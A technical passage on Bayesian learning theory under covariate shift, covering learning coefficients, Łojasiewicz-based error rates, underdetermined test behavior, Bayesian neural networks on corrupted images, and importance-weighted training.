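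Neither theorem requires a bounded density ratio, and the linear regression example shows how little the ratio can matter. The training inputs are d independent standard normal variables. If their mean moves by a vector α at test and their standard deviation becomes σ, the trace is |α|² + σ²d. In one dimension, moving only the mean by 1 makes the density ratio exp(x − ½), which is unbounded, yet the leading error only doubles. In ten dimensions, moving only the mean by a distance of 5 raises the trace from 10 to 35. The bound also requires more samples to take effect as the shift grows, from about d for a small shift to about d³ for a very large one.

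An experiment in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) is consistent with this. The labels followed a logistic rule in ten normally distributed inputs, and the learner was a logistic regression, so it could fit the rule well. Shifting the inputs had only a minor effect on the test error.

Ge and colleagues include one model with more than one optimum. In phase retrieval, the label is (β·x)² plus noise, so β and −β give the same prediction at every input. W0 has two points, both in W1, and they obtain the same kind of bound as for logistic regression. But the Fisher information is invertible at both points, as their general theorems assume, and they leave the case where it is not invertible to future work. Most singular models belong to that case. In the product model y = a·b·x with true slope 0, the information matrix is zero at the origin, so the trace formula is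 undefined there.

The product model can still be solved directly. Near the truth, the divergence at input x is approximately ½·x² times the square of the posterior mean of a·b. The training data determine that mean, and the test distribution affects the leading error only through the average of x². If this average rises from 1 to 4, the leading error quadruples from 1/(2n) to 2/n, while λ stays at 1/2. For an example with a bounded ratio, suppose every input has absolute value ½ or 2½, and the larger value makes up one eighth of the training inputs and five eighths of the test inputs. The mean squares are then 1 and 4, and ρ is 5 at the larger value and 3/7 at the smaller. In this case, M·G0(n) overestimates the error by a quarter.

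If the ratio lies between r and M, the 1/n coefficient in the expansion of Yamazaki and colleagues lies between rλ and Mλ. Where it falls in that range depends on the model. The product model is easy because x multiplies the whole function, so changing the inputs rescales every error equally.

### When the ratio is unbounded

If the test inputs include some that training never produced, K1 may exceed every multiple of K0. A weaker comparison still holds, based on a family of inequalities about how fast functions approach zero. Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved the first of these in the late 1950s. *Generalized Łojasiewicz's Inequality for Definable and Subanalytic Multifunctions* (Kosiba, 2023) states one for two continuous subanalytic functions f and g on a compact set. Subanalytic functions are a broad class that includes functions given near every point by convergent power series. If g is zero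 wherever f is zero, then |f| ≥ c·|g|^N everywhere on the set for some positive constants c and N.

Let f be K0 and g be K1. The requirement on their zeros is exactly that W0 lies inside W1. Rearranged, with α = 1/N, the inequality becomes

K1(w) ≤ C·K0(w)^α

We can always take α to be at most 1, because K0 is bounded on a compact set. A density ratio bounded by M gives α = 1 and C = M. If α is less than 1, a small training excess loss allows a much larger test excess loss. For example, with α = ½ and C = 1, a training excess loss of 0.0001 allows a test excess loss of up to 0.01.

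To turn this into a rate for G1(n), write ⟨K⟩ for the posterior average of K, and E for the average over training sets:

G1(n) ≤ E⟨K1⟩ ≤ C·E⟨K0^α⟩ ≤ C·(E⟨K0⟩)^α ≈ C·((λ+ν)/n)^α

The first step holds because the predictive distribution never does worse than the average of its members. The second is Łojasiewicz's inequality. The third holds because a power between 0 and 1 is a concave function, so the average of the power is at most the power of the average. The last substitutes (λ+ν)/n for E⟨K0⟩, where ν is again the singular fluctuation. Watanabe (2007) proved this result for the case where the truth is in the model, in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*. The test error therefore falls at least as fast as n^(−α). This rate under covariate shift comes from combining Watanabe's theorem, which concerns a single distribution, with Kosiba's, which is not about learning.

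The combination also covers some models that don't contain the truth. Hayashi and colleagues derive the same (λ+ν)/n term without assuming that the model contains the truth, provided the relatively finite variance condition holds. If W0 lies inside W1, one can subtract the minimum from each of K0 and K1 and then apply the inequality. The test error then approaches a value no higher than the lowest test loss the model can reach, at least as fast as n^(−α).

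Compactness is essential. Kosiba constructs two functions on the half-line from 0 to infinity for which the required exponent N increases by one on each successive unit interval, so no single N works for all of them. Smoothness is not enough. The function exp(−1/a²) has derivatives of every order but shrinks faster than any power of a as a approaches zero, and Watanabe warns that a prior of this shape near the truth can prevent even the training error from being proportional to 1/n. ReLU networks have kinks in their output, so Watanabe's theorem, which assumes an analytic model, does not cover them. Łojasiewicz's inequality still applies if the noise is normal and there are finitely many possible inputs, because the excess loss is then piecewise polynomial in the weights.

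### A lower learning coefficient and a slower test error

A model with one parameter shows how large the effect can be. Let a lie between 0 and 1 with a uniform prior, let the noise be standard normal, and let the mean of the label be

f(x,a) = a²·(1 − x) + a·x

The true parameter is a = 0. All training inputs are x = 0, where the model outputs a², and all test inputs are x = 1, where it outputs a. Hence K0 = a⁴/2 and K1 = a²/2. Both are zero only at a = 0, so W0 = W1 = {0}, even though the training and test inputs don't overlap.

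The share of parameters with K0 below ε is (2ε)^¼, which makes λ0 equal to 1/4 and the training error 1/(4n). For the test error, note that n examples determine the output a² to within about 1/√n. They therefore determine a only to within about n^(−¼), and its square, which sets the test error, shrinks like n^(−½). Evaluating the posterior integrals numerically gives

G1(n) ≈ 0.226/√n

At n = 10,000 the training error is 0.000025 nats and the test error is 0.0023, about 90 times as large. The Łojasiewicz rate is exact here, since K1 equals K0^½/√2. The chain of inequalities gives a bound of 0.0046, twice the actual test error.

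If the model had trained at x = 1, its learning coefficient would have been higher, at 1/2, but its error at x = 1 after 10,000 examples would have been 0.00005. A model trained at x = 0 needs about 20 million examples to reach the same error at x = 1.

Adding a small share of test inputs to the training data has a similar effect. If 1% of the training inputs are x = 1, the term in a² dominates K0 close to zero, and λ0 doubles to 1/2. The leading training error also doubles, from 1/(4n) to 1/(2n). The density ratio is now at most 100, so the test error falls like 1/n, specifically as 50/n. At a million examples the test error is 0.00005 nats, compared with 0.00023 without the added test inputs. Choosing the training distribution with the smaller λ0 would therefore give the larger test error.

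Replacing a² by a higher power a^k makes the contrast stronger:

| Output at x = 0 | λ0 | Training error | Test error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/(2n) | 1/n | 2 times as much |
| a² | 1/4 | 1/(4n) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| a⁴ | 1/8 | 1/(8n) | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| a¹⁰ | 1/20 | 1/(20n) | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times as much |

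The flatter the training loss is near the truth, the smaller λ0 is and the less the training data reveal about a.

The volume law extends part of this to other models. After n examples, the posterior spreads over a region whose prior probability is about n^(−λ0), ignoring logarithms. The parameters with test excess loss below δ have prior probability about δ^λ1, so they can make up most of the posterior only if δ^λ1 is at least about n^(−λ0). A typical parameter drawn from the posterior therefore has a test excess loss of at least the order of n^(−λ0/λ1). If λ0 is smaller than λ1, this lower bound shrinks more slowly than 1/n. In the a² model, λ0/λ1 is ½, which matches the observed exponent. If the density ratio is bounded, λ1 is at most λ0, and the lower bound shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

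This limit applies to single parameters, and the predictive distribution sometimes does better. Suppose a ranges from −1 to 1 in the a² model. Training at x = 0 cannot distinguish a from −a, so the posterior is symmetric and the average prediction at x = 1 is zero, which is correct. The predictive distribution is then only slightly too wide, and its test error is about 1/(8n), even lower than the training error. A single parameter drawn from the same posterior, which corresponds to deploying one trained network, still has an average test excess loss of 0.0030 nats at n = 10,000, more than 200 times the error of the predictive distribution.

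A large λ0 does not guarantee a fast rate, because α also depends on the shape of the loss. *Improved Effective Łojasiewicz Inequality and Applications* (Basu and Mohammad-Nezhad, 2022) proves that for functions described by polynomials of degree at most s in d variables, N never needs to exceed (8s)^(2(d+7)). This bound is very large, but the paper also gives an example in which N must be at least s^d, so exponential growth with d is unavoidable in general.

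Their example can be written as a regression. The model has ten weights between 0 and 1, whose true values are all zero. At the ten training inputs it outputs w2 − w1², w3 − w2², and so on up to w10 − w9², then w10². At the test input it outputs w1. All ten training outputs are zero only if every weight is zero, so W0 lies inside W1. But if each weight is the square of the one before it, the first nine outputs are exactly zero and the last is w1 to the power 1,024. With a uniform prior, λ0 is 4.5 plus 1/2,048, about nine times λ1, and α is 1/1,024. With a million examples, 100,000 at each input, the training error is about 0.0000045 nats, and the data rule out only values of w1 above roughly 0.994. Halving the typical test loss would take about 2^1,024 times as much data.

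## When the training data leave test behavior undetermined

W0 may contain parameters that predict perfectly on the training inputs and wrongly on the test inputs. More training data of the same kind can't rule them out, because any two parameters that reproduce the labelling rule at every training input give each training label the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their densities by the same factor for each example, so the ratio of their posterior densities stays at its prior value.

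### Two features that always agree in training

The effect already appears in a regression with two features:

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + noise

The noise is standard normal, and each weight has an independent standard normal prior. The true weights are (1, 0), so only x1 affects the output. In every training example x1 and x2 are equal, both 1 or both −1. The test input is (1, −1), where the features differ.

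In training the output depends only on the sum of the weights, and at test it depends only on their difference:

K0 = ½·(w1 + w2 − 1)²

K1 = ½·(w1 − w2 − 1)²

W0 is the line where the weights sum to 1, and it meets W1 only at the true parameter. K0 is constant along this line and increases away from it, so λ = 1/2, m = 1, and the training error is about 1/(2n).

Under the prior, the sum and the difference are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 2. The training data carry information about the sum alone, and the difference keeps its prior distribution. Adding the noise gives a predictive distribution at (1, −1) of N(0, 3), a normal with mean 0 and variance 3, whereas the true labels follow N(1, 1). The test error is

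G1(n) = ½·[log 3 + (1 + 1²)/3 − 1] = 0.38 nats

for every n, including zero. After 10,000 examples the training error is 0.00005 nats, and the test error is the same as before training began. In the expansion of Yamazaki and colleagues, 0.38 is the constant c1 − c0, and the coefficient of 1/n is zero.

Bayesian averaging is not at fault, because no method can tell from these training data whether the truth is (1, 0) or (0, 1). The training data have the same distribution under both, but the test labels follow N(1, 1) under (1, 0) and N(−1, 1) under (0, 1). A method that predicts N(1, 1) has no error under (1, 0) and an error of 2 nats under (0, 1). An equal mixture of the two normals has an error of 0.34 nats under either truth, and no method trained on these data can guarantee less under both. Labelled examples at (1, −1) would distinguish the two truths.

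A single parameter usually does worse than the average. A parameter drawn at random from the posterior has a mean test excess loss of 1.5 nats. The most probable parameter, which for large n is (½, ½), predicts N(0, 1) and has a test excess loss of 0.5 nats.

### How the prior sets the limit

As in the earlier regression with an input that never varied in training, changing the prior changes the limit but not λ. The priors below are all independent normals with mean 0, and each gives λ = 1/2 and a training error of 1/(2n) to leading order.

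| Standard deviation for w1 | Standard deviation for w2 | Prediction at (1, −1) for large n | Limit of G1(n), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | N(0, 3) | 0.38 |
| 10 | 10 | N(0, 201) | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | N(0, 1.02) | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.1 | N(0.98, 1.04) | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 1 | N(−0.98, 1.04) | 1.89 |

The two priors with unequal widths have the same free energy and WAIC, but their test errors differ by a factor of about 3,000 because one prior happens to favor the feature that matters and the other favors its duplicate. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data, such as knowing that x2 is a by-product of the measuring equipment.

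The same problem arises in practice when the features only nearly agree. Suppose x1 and x2 differ by 0.02 in each training example, with a random sign. The model is now regular, λ is 1, W0 contains only the true parameter, and the test error must go to zero as the number of examples grows. With standard normal priors, the error is still 0.38 nats after 100 examples, 0.22 after 10,000 and 0.005 after a million. Asymptotically, this model belongs with the favorable cases of the previous section, but with a few thousand examples it fails in essentially the same way as with identical features.

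### Which part of W0 the posterior prefers

In the two-feature regression K0 rises equally steeply from every point of the line. In most singular models some parts of W0 are flatter than others, and since their losses are equal, the trade-off between loss and λ favors the flattest. The posterior weight of part i is proportional to

n^(−λi) · (log n)^(mi − 1)

times a factor that stays of constant order, where λi and mi are the learning coefficient and multiplicity near that part. If two parts have coefficients that differ by ½, then every hundredfold increase in the data multiplies the odds in favor of the flatter one by ten.

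Flatness is a property of the training loss, so it may favor a part of W0 where test predictions are wrong. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, with uniform priors between 0 and 1, and standard normal noise. It outputs a·b² at the only training input and a at the test input, and the true output is 0 at both. Then K0 = ½·a²b⁴, and W0 consists of two edges of the square. The edge a = 0, where the test prediction is right, has a local learning coefficient of 1/2. The edge b = 0 is flatter, with a coefficient of 1/4, but the test output there can be anything from 0 to 1.

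If we ignore the label noise, the part of the square with b above ½ holds about 6% of the posterior after 10,000 examples and 0.6% after 100 million. The rest concentrates near b = 0. Along that edge the density of a tends to ½·a^(−½), which also favors small values, but not strongly enough to bring the test error to zero. The test error tends to about 0.05 nats.

If the model output b instead of a at the test input, the flatter edge would be the correct one and the test error would go to zero. W0 would still contain wrong parameters, but the posterior would concentrate away from them. So the test error doesn't necessarily persist just because W0 does not lie inside W1.

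In general, let μ be the distribution on W0 to which the posterior tends. The limiting prediction p* is the average of p(y|x,w) over μ, and when the model contains the truth,

G1(n) → ∫ q1(x) · KL(q(y|x) ‖ p*(y|x)) dx

This limit is zero only if the averaged prediction is right at almost all test inputs. In both worked examples, μ is the same for every training set. In other singular models, label noise can shift the posterior towards different parts of W0 in different training sets, and G1(n) then tends to the average of this expression over those outcomes.

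### Bayesian networks on corrupted images

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found evidence that the problem affects neural networks. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, they tested a much closer approximation to the posterior than earlier approximate Bayesian methods had used, and found that it often did worse than ordinary training on shifted test data. The result was unexpected because researchers had come to regard those earlier methods as a safeguard against such shifts.

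They drew networks from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the parameter as a particle moving over the loss surface. Their version used the whole training set at every step. The method needs so much computation that they had to use small networks, and even these took hours on eight processors. Each run made 100 draws and discarded the first ten. For ordinary training, they searched for the single most probable parameter by stochastic gradient descent, with a penalty on large weights.

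The training sets were MNIST, 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, 50,000 small color photographs in ten classes. The test sets were versions of both with noise, blur and other damage added. The table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST. The last column is for mean-field variational inference, an approximation that needs little compute and treats the weights as independent normal variables.

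| Test images | Ordinary training | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |

The reversal is clearest in a larger network from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. On undamaged CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian average was more accurate than the ordinarily trained network by over five percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, which people can still recognize, its accuracy was only 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinarily trained network.

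Izmailov and colleagues traced much of this to pixels that are zero in every image, as many near the border are in MNIST. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it never affects the training likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior. Each sampled network therefore has random weights on these pixels, and those weights affect its predictions when test images contain noise there. Ordinary training with a penalty on weight size drives the same weights to zero, because only the penalty affects them.

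Their theorem extends this to any linear dependence among the inputs. Suppose every training input satisfies

c1·x1 + c2·x2 + … + cm·xm = c0

for fixed constants whose squares add up to one, and suppose the first-layer weights and biases have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance α². Then for each neuron in the first hidden layer, with weights w1 to wm and bias b, the combination

c1·w1 + c2·w2 + … + cm·wm − c0·b

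still has the distribution N(0, α²) after training, while the most probable parameter sets it to zero. In the two-feature regression the dependence is x1 − x2 = 0, and the combination is the difference of the weights divided by √2.

This was checked on MNIST by measuring the sampled first-layer weights along the principal components of the training images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along directions with little or no variation, the weights had almost exactly their prior distribution. Noise along the 50 least variable directions hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the ordinarily trained network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 most variable directions.

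Convolutional networks apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, so the relevant dependencies are those among the pixels within a patch. Shifting the whole image sideways changes the patches little, and Bayesian convolutional networks performed well on shifted images. They performed badly on images with Gaussian noise, which breaks the dependencies.

### When setting the unknown weights to zero is right

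A dependence among the inputs harms linear regression less than it harms a neural network. In linear regression, the mean of the Bayesian prediction equals the prediction of the most probable parameter, as Izmailov and colleagues prove in an appendix, and only the uncertainty grows. A network, however, applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sums. Suppose a pixel that was dark throughout training takes the value c at test, its weight still follows a standard normal distribution, and nothing else reaches the neuron. The weighted sum has mean zero, but a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, produces a mean output of about 0.4·c, so later layers receive a signal unrelated to the digit.

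Ordinary training has a second advantage on these images. Whether a border pixel is lit is unrelated to which digit someone wrote, so the correct weight is zero. The two-feature regression shows how much this advantage depends on the truth. All three truths below produce the same training distribution.

| True weights | Test error of the Bayesian average | Test error of the most probable parameter |
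|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 0.22 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| (2, −1) | 1.72 | 4.5 |

The most probable parameter predicts better when the new direction is irrelevant, as with noise on a photograph. If the direction matters, averaging over parameters has lower loss because its prediction is wider.

Accuracy also makes the Bayesian averages look worse than log loss does, and the theory applies to log loss. On CIFAR-10 with the small convolutional network, the Bayesian averages had better log loss than ordinary training on average over the corruptions, though worse under strong impulse noise and pixelation. For the larger network, the earlier study found their log loss slightly worse on average at the strongest level of damage. Accuracy collapses on noisy digits without an equally large rise in G1(n).

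### A prior that follows the training inputs

The proposed remedy changes the prior of the first layer. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the first-layer weights of each neuron get the prior

N(0, αΣ + εI)

where α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. Directions in which the inputs vary a great deal keep a wide prior, and directions in which they never vary get variance ε. The labels play no part in it. With this prior the accuracy of a convolutional network on noisy MNIST digits rose from 32.7% to 58.3%, and on impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%.

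The prior gave no significant improvement on brightness and fog, which shift the average intensity of the whole image. Another prior, designed for these cases, keeps the sum of the weights in each convolutional filter small. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average still did worse than ordinary training.

The covariance prior encodes the assumption that directions unseen in training don't matter. In the two-feature regression, it would keep the difference between the weights near zero. The limiting error would then rise from 0.38 to about 0.5 nats if the true weights are (1, 0), and fall from 0.22 to nearly zero if they are (½, ½).

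One of the team's experiments has the same structure as the two-feature example. They altered the MNIST training images so that ten pixels revealed the digit perfectly, then removed this clue from the test images. A network could fit the training data using either the pen strokes or the ten pixels. With the convolutional network, test accuracy fell to 48.6% under ordinary training, compared with 64.3% for the Bayesian average and 73.0% for an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. The covariance prior made almost no difference, at 64.4%. With the fully connected network, the prior lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. These results are expected, because the ten pixels vary strongly across the training set and the prior therefore allows them large weights.

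### Later work on the explanation

More recent studies test parts of this account without repeating the experiment. In the study closest to its mechanism, *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) drew up to ten million posterior samples from small networks. They approximate the posterior near a well-fitting parameter by a normal distribution whose precision is the curvature of the training loss plus the precision of the prior. In directions that leave all training outputs unchanged, the curvature is zero, so the posterior covariance equals the prior covariance. They call this prior conformity. Redundant groups of neurons became more common as networks grew, and appeared in nearly every posterior sample.

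Many of those flat directions are harmless. For example, doubling the weights entering a ReLU neuron and halving the weights leaving it doesn't change the network's output on any input, including test inputs. Only directions that are flat on the training inputs but not elsewhere can change the network's predictions under a shift. Kobialka and colleagues used neuron activations on the training data in their search, so it doesn't separate the two kinds, and they did not test their networks on shifted inputs.

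Approximations that need less computation still do well on shifted data. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, trained networks to recognize sleep stages from 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice. They tested nine approximate methods on narcoleptic mice, on mice from other laboratories and on rats. Averaging generally improved accuracy and calibration on the shifted recordings, but the gains on unshifted recordings were modest. The best methods combined several separately trained networks.

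This does not contradict the 2021 result, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was not among the nine methods and most of those methods start from a solution found by ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues had already argued that ensembles are robust because they average over solutions whose undetermined weights are near zero. Sørensen and colleagues say it is unsettled whether approximate averaging systematically improves reliability under shift.

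Results for the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network, vary with the type of image corruption. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) reports that one low-rank version cut log loss from 2.78 to 1.33 on images reduced to their edges but raised it from 0.29 to 0.35 on foggy images.

A different response is to let the prior depend on the test inputs. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, start from a logistic regression in which one of two features is constant during training but varies at test. Many decision boundaries fit the training data equally well. In the usual Bayesian model, a new test input doesn't change the posterior. With their prior it does, so the model can become less certain far from the training data. To learn how much to adjust,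 they draw small random subsets of the training data, whose input distributions differ by chance, and use these as simulated shifts. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

Such a prior changes how the model averages over W0 and can prevent false confidence. But it uses no test labels, so in the two-feature regression it provides no evidence favoring (1, 0) over (0, 1), and the 0.34-nat floor still applies.

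### When different predictions tie

In the examples above, all parameters in W0 make the same predictions in training. Nagayasu and Watanabe's *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* works out the terms that arise when parameters in W0 make different predictions that are equally wrong.

In their example, the true curve rises from 0 to 1, stays level and falls back to 0, symmetrically about x = 0. The model is a single S-shaped curve, which can rise or fall but not both. One best fit follows the rise and misses the fall. Its mirror image follows the fall and misses the rise, with the same average loss.

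With finitely many tied predictions, they prove that the average free energy is

E[F(n)] = n·L(w0) − μ·√n + λ̂·log n − (m̂ − 1)·log log n + O(1)

Here μ is a non-negative number (not the distribution above), and λ̂ and m̂ are averages of the local coefficients and multiplicities, weighted by how often each fit wins. For two tied predictions pA and pB,

μ = √( Var[log pA − log pB] / (2π) )

where the variance is over one training example. Simulations of the S-shaped model with 100 to 600 examples agreed with the formula up to a bounded difference. If the average loss on new training-type data has an expansion of this kind too, it must be

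L(w0) − μ/(2√n) + o(1/√n)

The loss approaches its limit from below, so more data make the average prediction slightly worse. For example, suppose the labels follow N(0, 1) and the model contains only N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), each with an excess loss of ½ nat. An equal mixture of the two would have an excess loss of just 0.13 nats. But after n examples, the log odds between the candidates have a standard deviation of 2√n, so the posterior nearly always concentrates on one of them. Both candidates get at least 10% of the posterior weight in about 9% of training sets at n = 100, and in 0.9% at n = 10,000. Because these mixtures become rarer, the average excess loss rises from about 0.46 to 0.496 nats between those two sample sizes.

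Random differences of order √n also outweigh the preference for flat regions. Suppose two tied fits have log odds that vary this much and local learning coefficients that differ by 10. If they made identical training predictions, the posterior would favor the flatter one by a factor of about 10³⁰ after 1,000 examples, apart from constants. Because their predictions differ, the posterior favors the flatter one in roughly 86% of training sets at that size, 68% at 10,000 examples and 53% at a million. This percentage approaches 50% as the number of examples grows, whatever the coefficients.

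The theorem by Nagayasu and Watanabe assumes that the new example comes from the training distribution, where tied fits have the same loss by definition. Under a shift, tied fits can have different test losses, so it matters which one the posterior favors. Suppose the test inputs in their S-shaped example come only from the left half of the training range, so that the density ratio never exceeds 2. With the noise level of their simulations, the fit that follows the rise has a test excess loss of about 0.01 nats, and its mirror image has about 2.1. The expected test error tends to the average, about 1.05, which is also the limit of the training error, but an individual training set leads to one value or the other. The same could happen when two learned objectives tie in training. Noise in the training labels would determine which one the posterior favors, and a larger sample would strengthen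 that preference without making the favored objective more likely to be the right one.

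## Training with importance weights

When training inputs cover the test inputs in the wrong proportions, one can correct the proportions during training. Importance weighting raises each example's likelihood to a power set by its density ratio:

weighted posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · p(y1|x1,w)^(ρ(x1)^τ) · … · p(yn|xn,w)^(ρ(xn)^τ)

Importance weighting multiplies the log likelihood of example i by ρ(xi)^τ. At τ = 1, an example with ρ(xi) = 5 counts as five identical examples, and one with ρ(xi) = 0.2 counts as a fifth of an example.

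The idea of training with importance weights comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) develops it for maximum likelihood and applies it to Bayesian prediction. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits Shimodaira with both the full weight and the weight raised to a power τ between 0 and 1.

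When τ = 0, every weight is 1 and this is ordinary training. When τ = 1, the average training loss equals the test loss, because weighting by ρ turns averages under q0 into averages under q1. The posterior therefore concentrates near W1 instead of W0. When τ is between 0 and 1, the average training loss is proportional to the loss under an intermediate distribution, whose density is proportional to q0(x)^(1−τ) · q1(x)^τ.

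The weighted posterior is not an ordinary posterior, so we need a separate proof that it concentrates on the minimizers. According to *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026), earlier theory mostly covers losses that are sums over examples and have a minimizer. The weighted log likelihood has both properties if the parameter set is compact and the loss is continuous.

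In the S-shaped example with test inputs only from the left half, weighting breaks the tie. The weights are 2 on the left and 0 on the right, so only the curve that follows the rise is optimal.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, fit a straight line to sinc(x) plus normal noise of standard deviation 0.25. They draw 50 training inputs from N(0, 1) and the test inputs from N(0.5, 0.3²). No line matches the curve, so the best line depends on where the inputs lie.

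Taking sinc(x) as sin(πx)/(πx), one can calculate the line each posterior approaches as n grows. The curve and the training distribution are both symmetric about zero, so the best training line is flat. The test inputs lie on the falling side of the central peak, where the best line slopes downward.

| τ | Limiting line | Test loss above the best line, in nats | Effective sample size when n = 50 |
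|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 50 |
| ½ | 0.94 − 0.78x | 0.04 | 25 |
| 1 | 1.09 − 1.00x | 0 | 18 |

The last column shows the price. Weighting makes the result depend more heavily on fewer examples, and statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals n when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single example has all the weight. For τ = 1 and large n, it is close to n divided by the average of ρ² under q0. That average is 2.75 here, so the 50 examples have an effective sample size of about 18. This is a rough guide because the formula treats the weights as unrelated to the losses they multiply.

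At τ = ½, the line's loss is within 0.04 nats of the best line's, and the effective sample size is a third larger than at τ = 1. Shimodaira likewise found that, at moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between uniform weights and the full ratio. Choosing τ requires an estimate of test loss, and Iba and Yano use PCIC to get one.

### When the model contains the truth

If the model is correct, the main reason for weighting disappears. As Tian (2024) points out in *Lecture 3*, the true parameter has the lowest expected log loss at every input, so it is optimal under every input distribution, with or without weights. Weighting can still increase the variance.

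For regular models, the leading test error after weighting with τ = 1 is trace(G·H⁻¹)/(2n), where

G = E0[ρ² · (gradient of the log loss)(gradient of the log loss)ᵀ]

H = E1[matrix of second derivatives of the log loss]

Without weights, the trace is that of I0⁻¹·I1, as before. Ge and colleagues show that for a correct model the weighted trace is never smaller than this one. Shimodaira had already proved that uniform weights are asymptotically best among weighted likelihood methods in this case, and Ge and colleagues' lower bound extends this result to all estimators, up to a constant factor.

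In their linear regression with normal inputs, the unweighted trace is 2 and the weighted trace is 6.8 when the mean of a single input moves from 0 to 1. In the ten-dimensional case, the mean moves by 5 and the unweighted trace is only 35, but the average of ρ² is e²⁵, or about 72 billion. No realistic training set would then have an effective sample size above 1 by the large-n formula.

When the model is wrong, weighted maximum likelihood can do better than ordinary maximum likelihood. Ge and colleagues prove that in some such cases the ordinary estimate converges to the wrong parameter, while the weighted estimate converges to the parameter that best fits the test distribution. The excess loss of the weighted estimate is then, with high probability, at most a constant times trace(G·H⁻¹)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. They also construct a case in which no method can improve on this rate.

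The conditions are stricter than those for ordinary training. The density ratio must have a finite maximum M, the third derivatives of the loss must be bounded, and the weighted training loss must have a single local minimum with high probability, a condition that excludes most singular models.

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, give two objections to trying to avoid weights by choosing a model large enough to contain the truth. A model that is too complex has a very large variance, and choosing its size by ordinary cross-validation is biased under the shift. Ge and colleagues cite work showing that unweighted training can be suboptimal even in kernel regression, a very flexible method that fits smooth functions without a fixed number of parameters. In that setting, weighting with capped ratios is optimal if the average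 of ρ² is finite.

### Weights that must themselves be estimated

In practice the ratio is unknown, and dividing one estimated density by another works poorly in high dimensions. Sugiyama and colleagues estimate the ratio directly as a sum of bell-shaped functions centered on test inputs. They choose non-negative coefficients that maximize the average logarithm of the estimated ratio over the test inputs, while keeping its average over the training inputs at 1. The method needs no labels. Its convergence theory assumes that the true ratio lies between two positive bounds wherever either distribution produces inputs.

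Errors in the estimated ratio pass into the trained model. A doubly robust method, which Kato and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits the damage with a second, preliminary model f̂0 of the labels. With estimated weights ρ̂ and squared loss, it chooses the function f that minimizes

average over training examples of ρ̂(x)·[(y − f(x))² − (f̂0(x) − f(x))²]

\+ average over test inputs of (f̂0(x) − f(x))²

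The second line uses the preliminary model's predictions as labels for the test inputs, and the first line uses real labels to correct those predictions. If either the weights are right or the preliminary model is right on average at every input, mistakes in the other cancel.

*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026) gives the first finite-sample guarantee for this method. Its bound on the test error contains four times the product of the root-mean-square errors of the ratio and the preliminary model, plus terms for the size of the function class and the number of examples. If each error shrinks like n^(−¼), their product shrinks like n^(−½). The usual bound for plain weighting instead contains the ratio error on its own. For parametric models, the paper also proves a rate of order 1/n, stated in terms of the Fisher information of the two distributions.

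These guarantees assume a finite ratio and a function class that contains the true regression function. For many parametric models, an unweighted fit already converges to that function in this setting, so the guarantees don't show that the method corrects for a wrong model.

Another way to reduce variance is to ignore changes that don't affect the labels. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes the ratio for a representation of the input that keeps all the information about the label. The new weight is the average of ρ over inputs with the same representation, which removes variation. For a fixed class of bounded linear predictors, this never raises the leading term of the expected test loss. If only one input in the ten-dimensional regression affected the label and the mean shifted only in the other nine, weights based on that one input would all be 1.

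### What changes in a singular model

The weighted free energy depends on the learning coefficient of the weighted loss, which can differ from λ0 even if the ratio is bounded above and below. The earlier argument that such bounds keep λ the same applies only when the model contains the truth.

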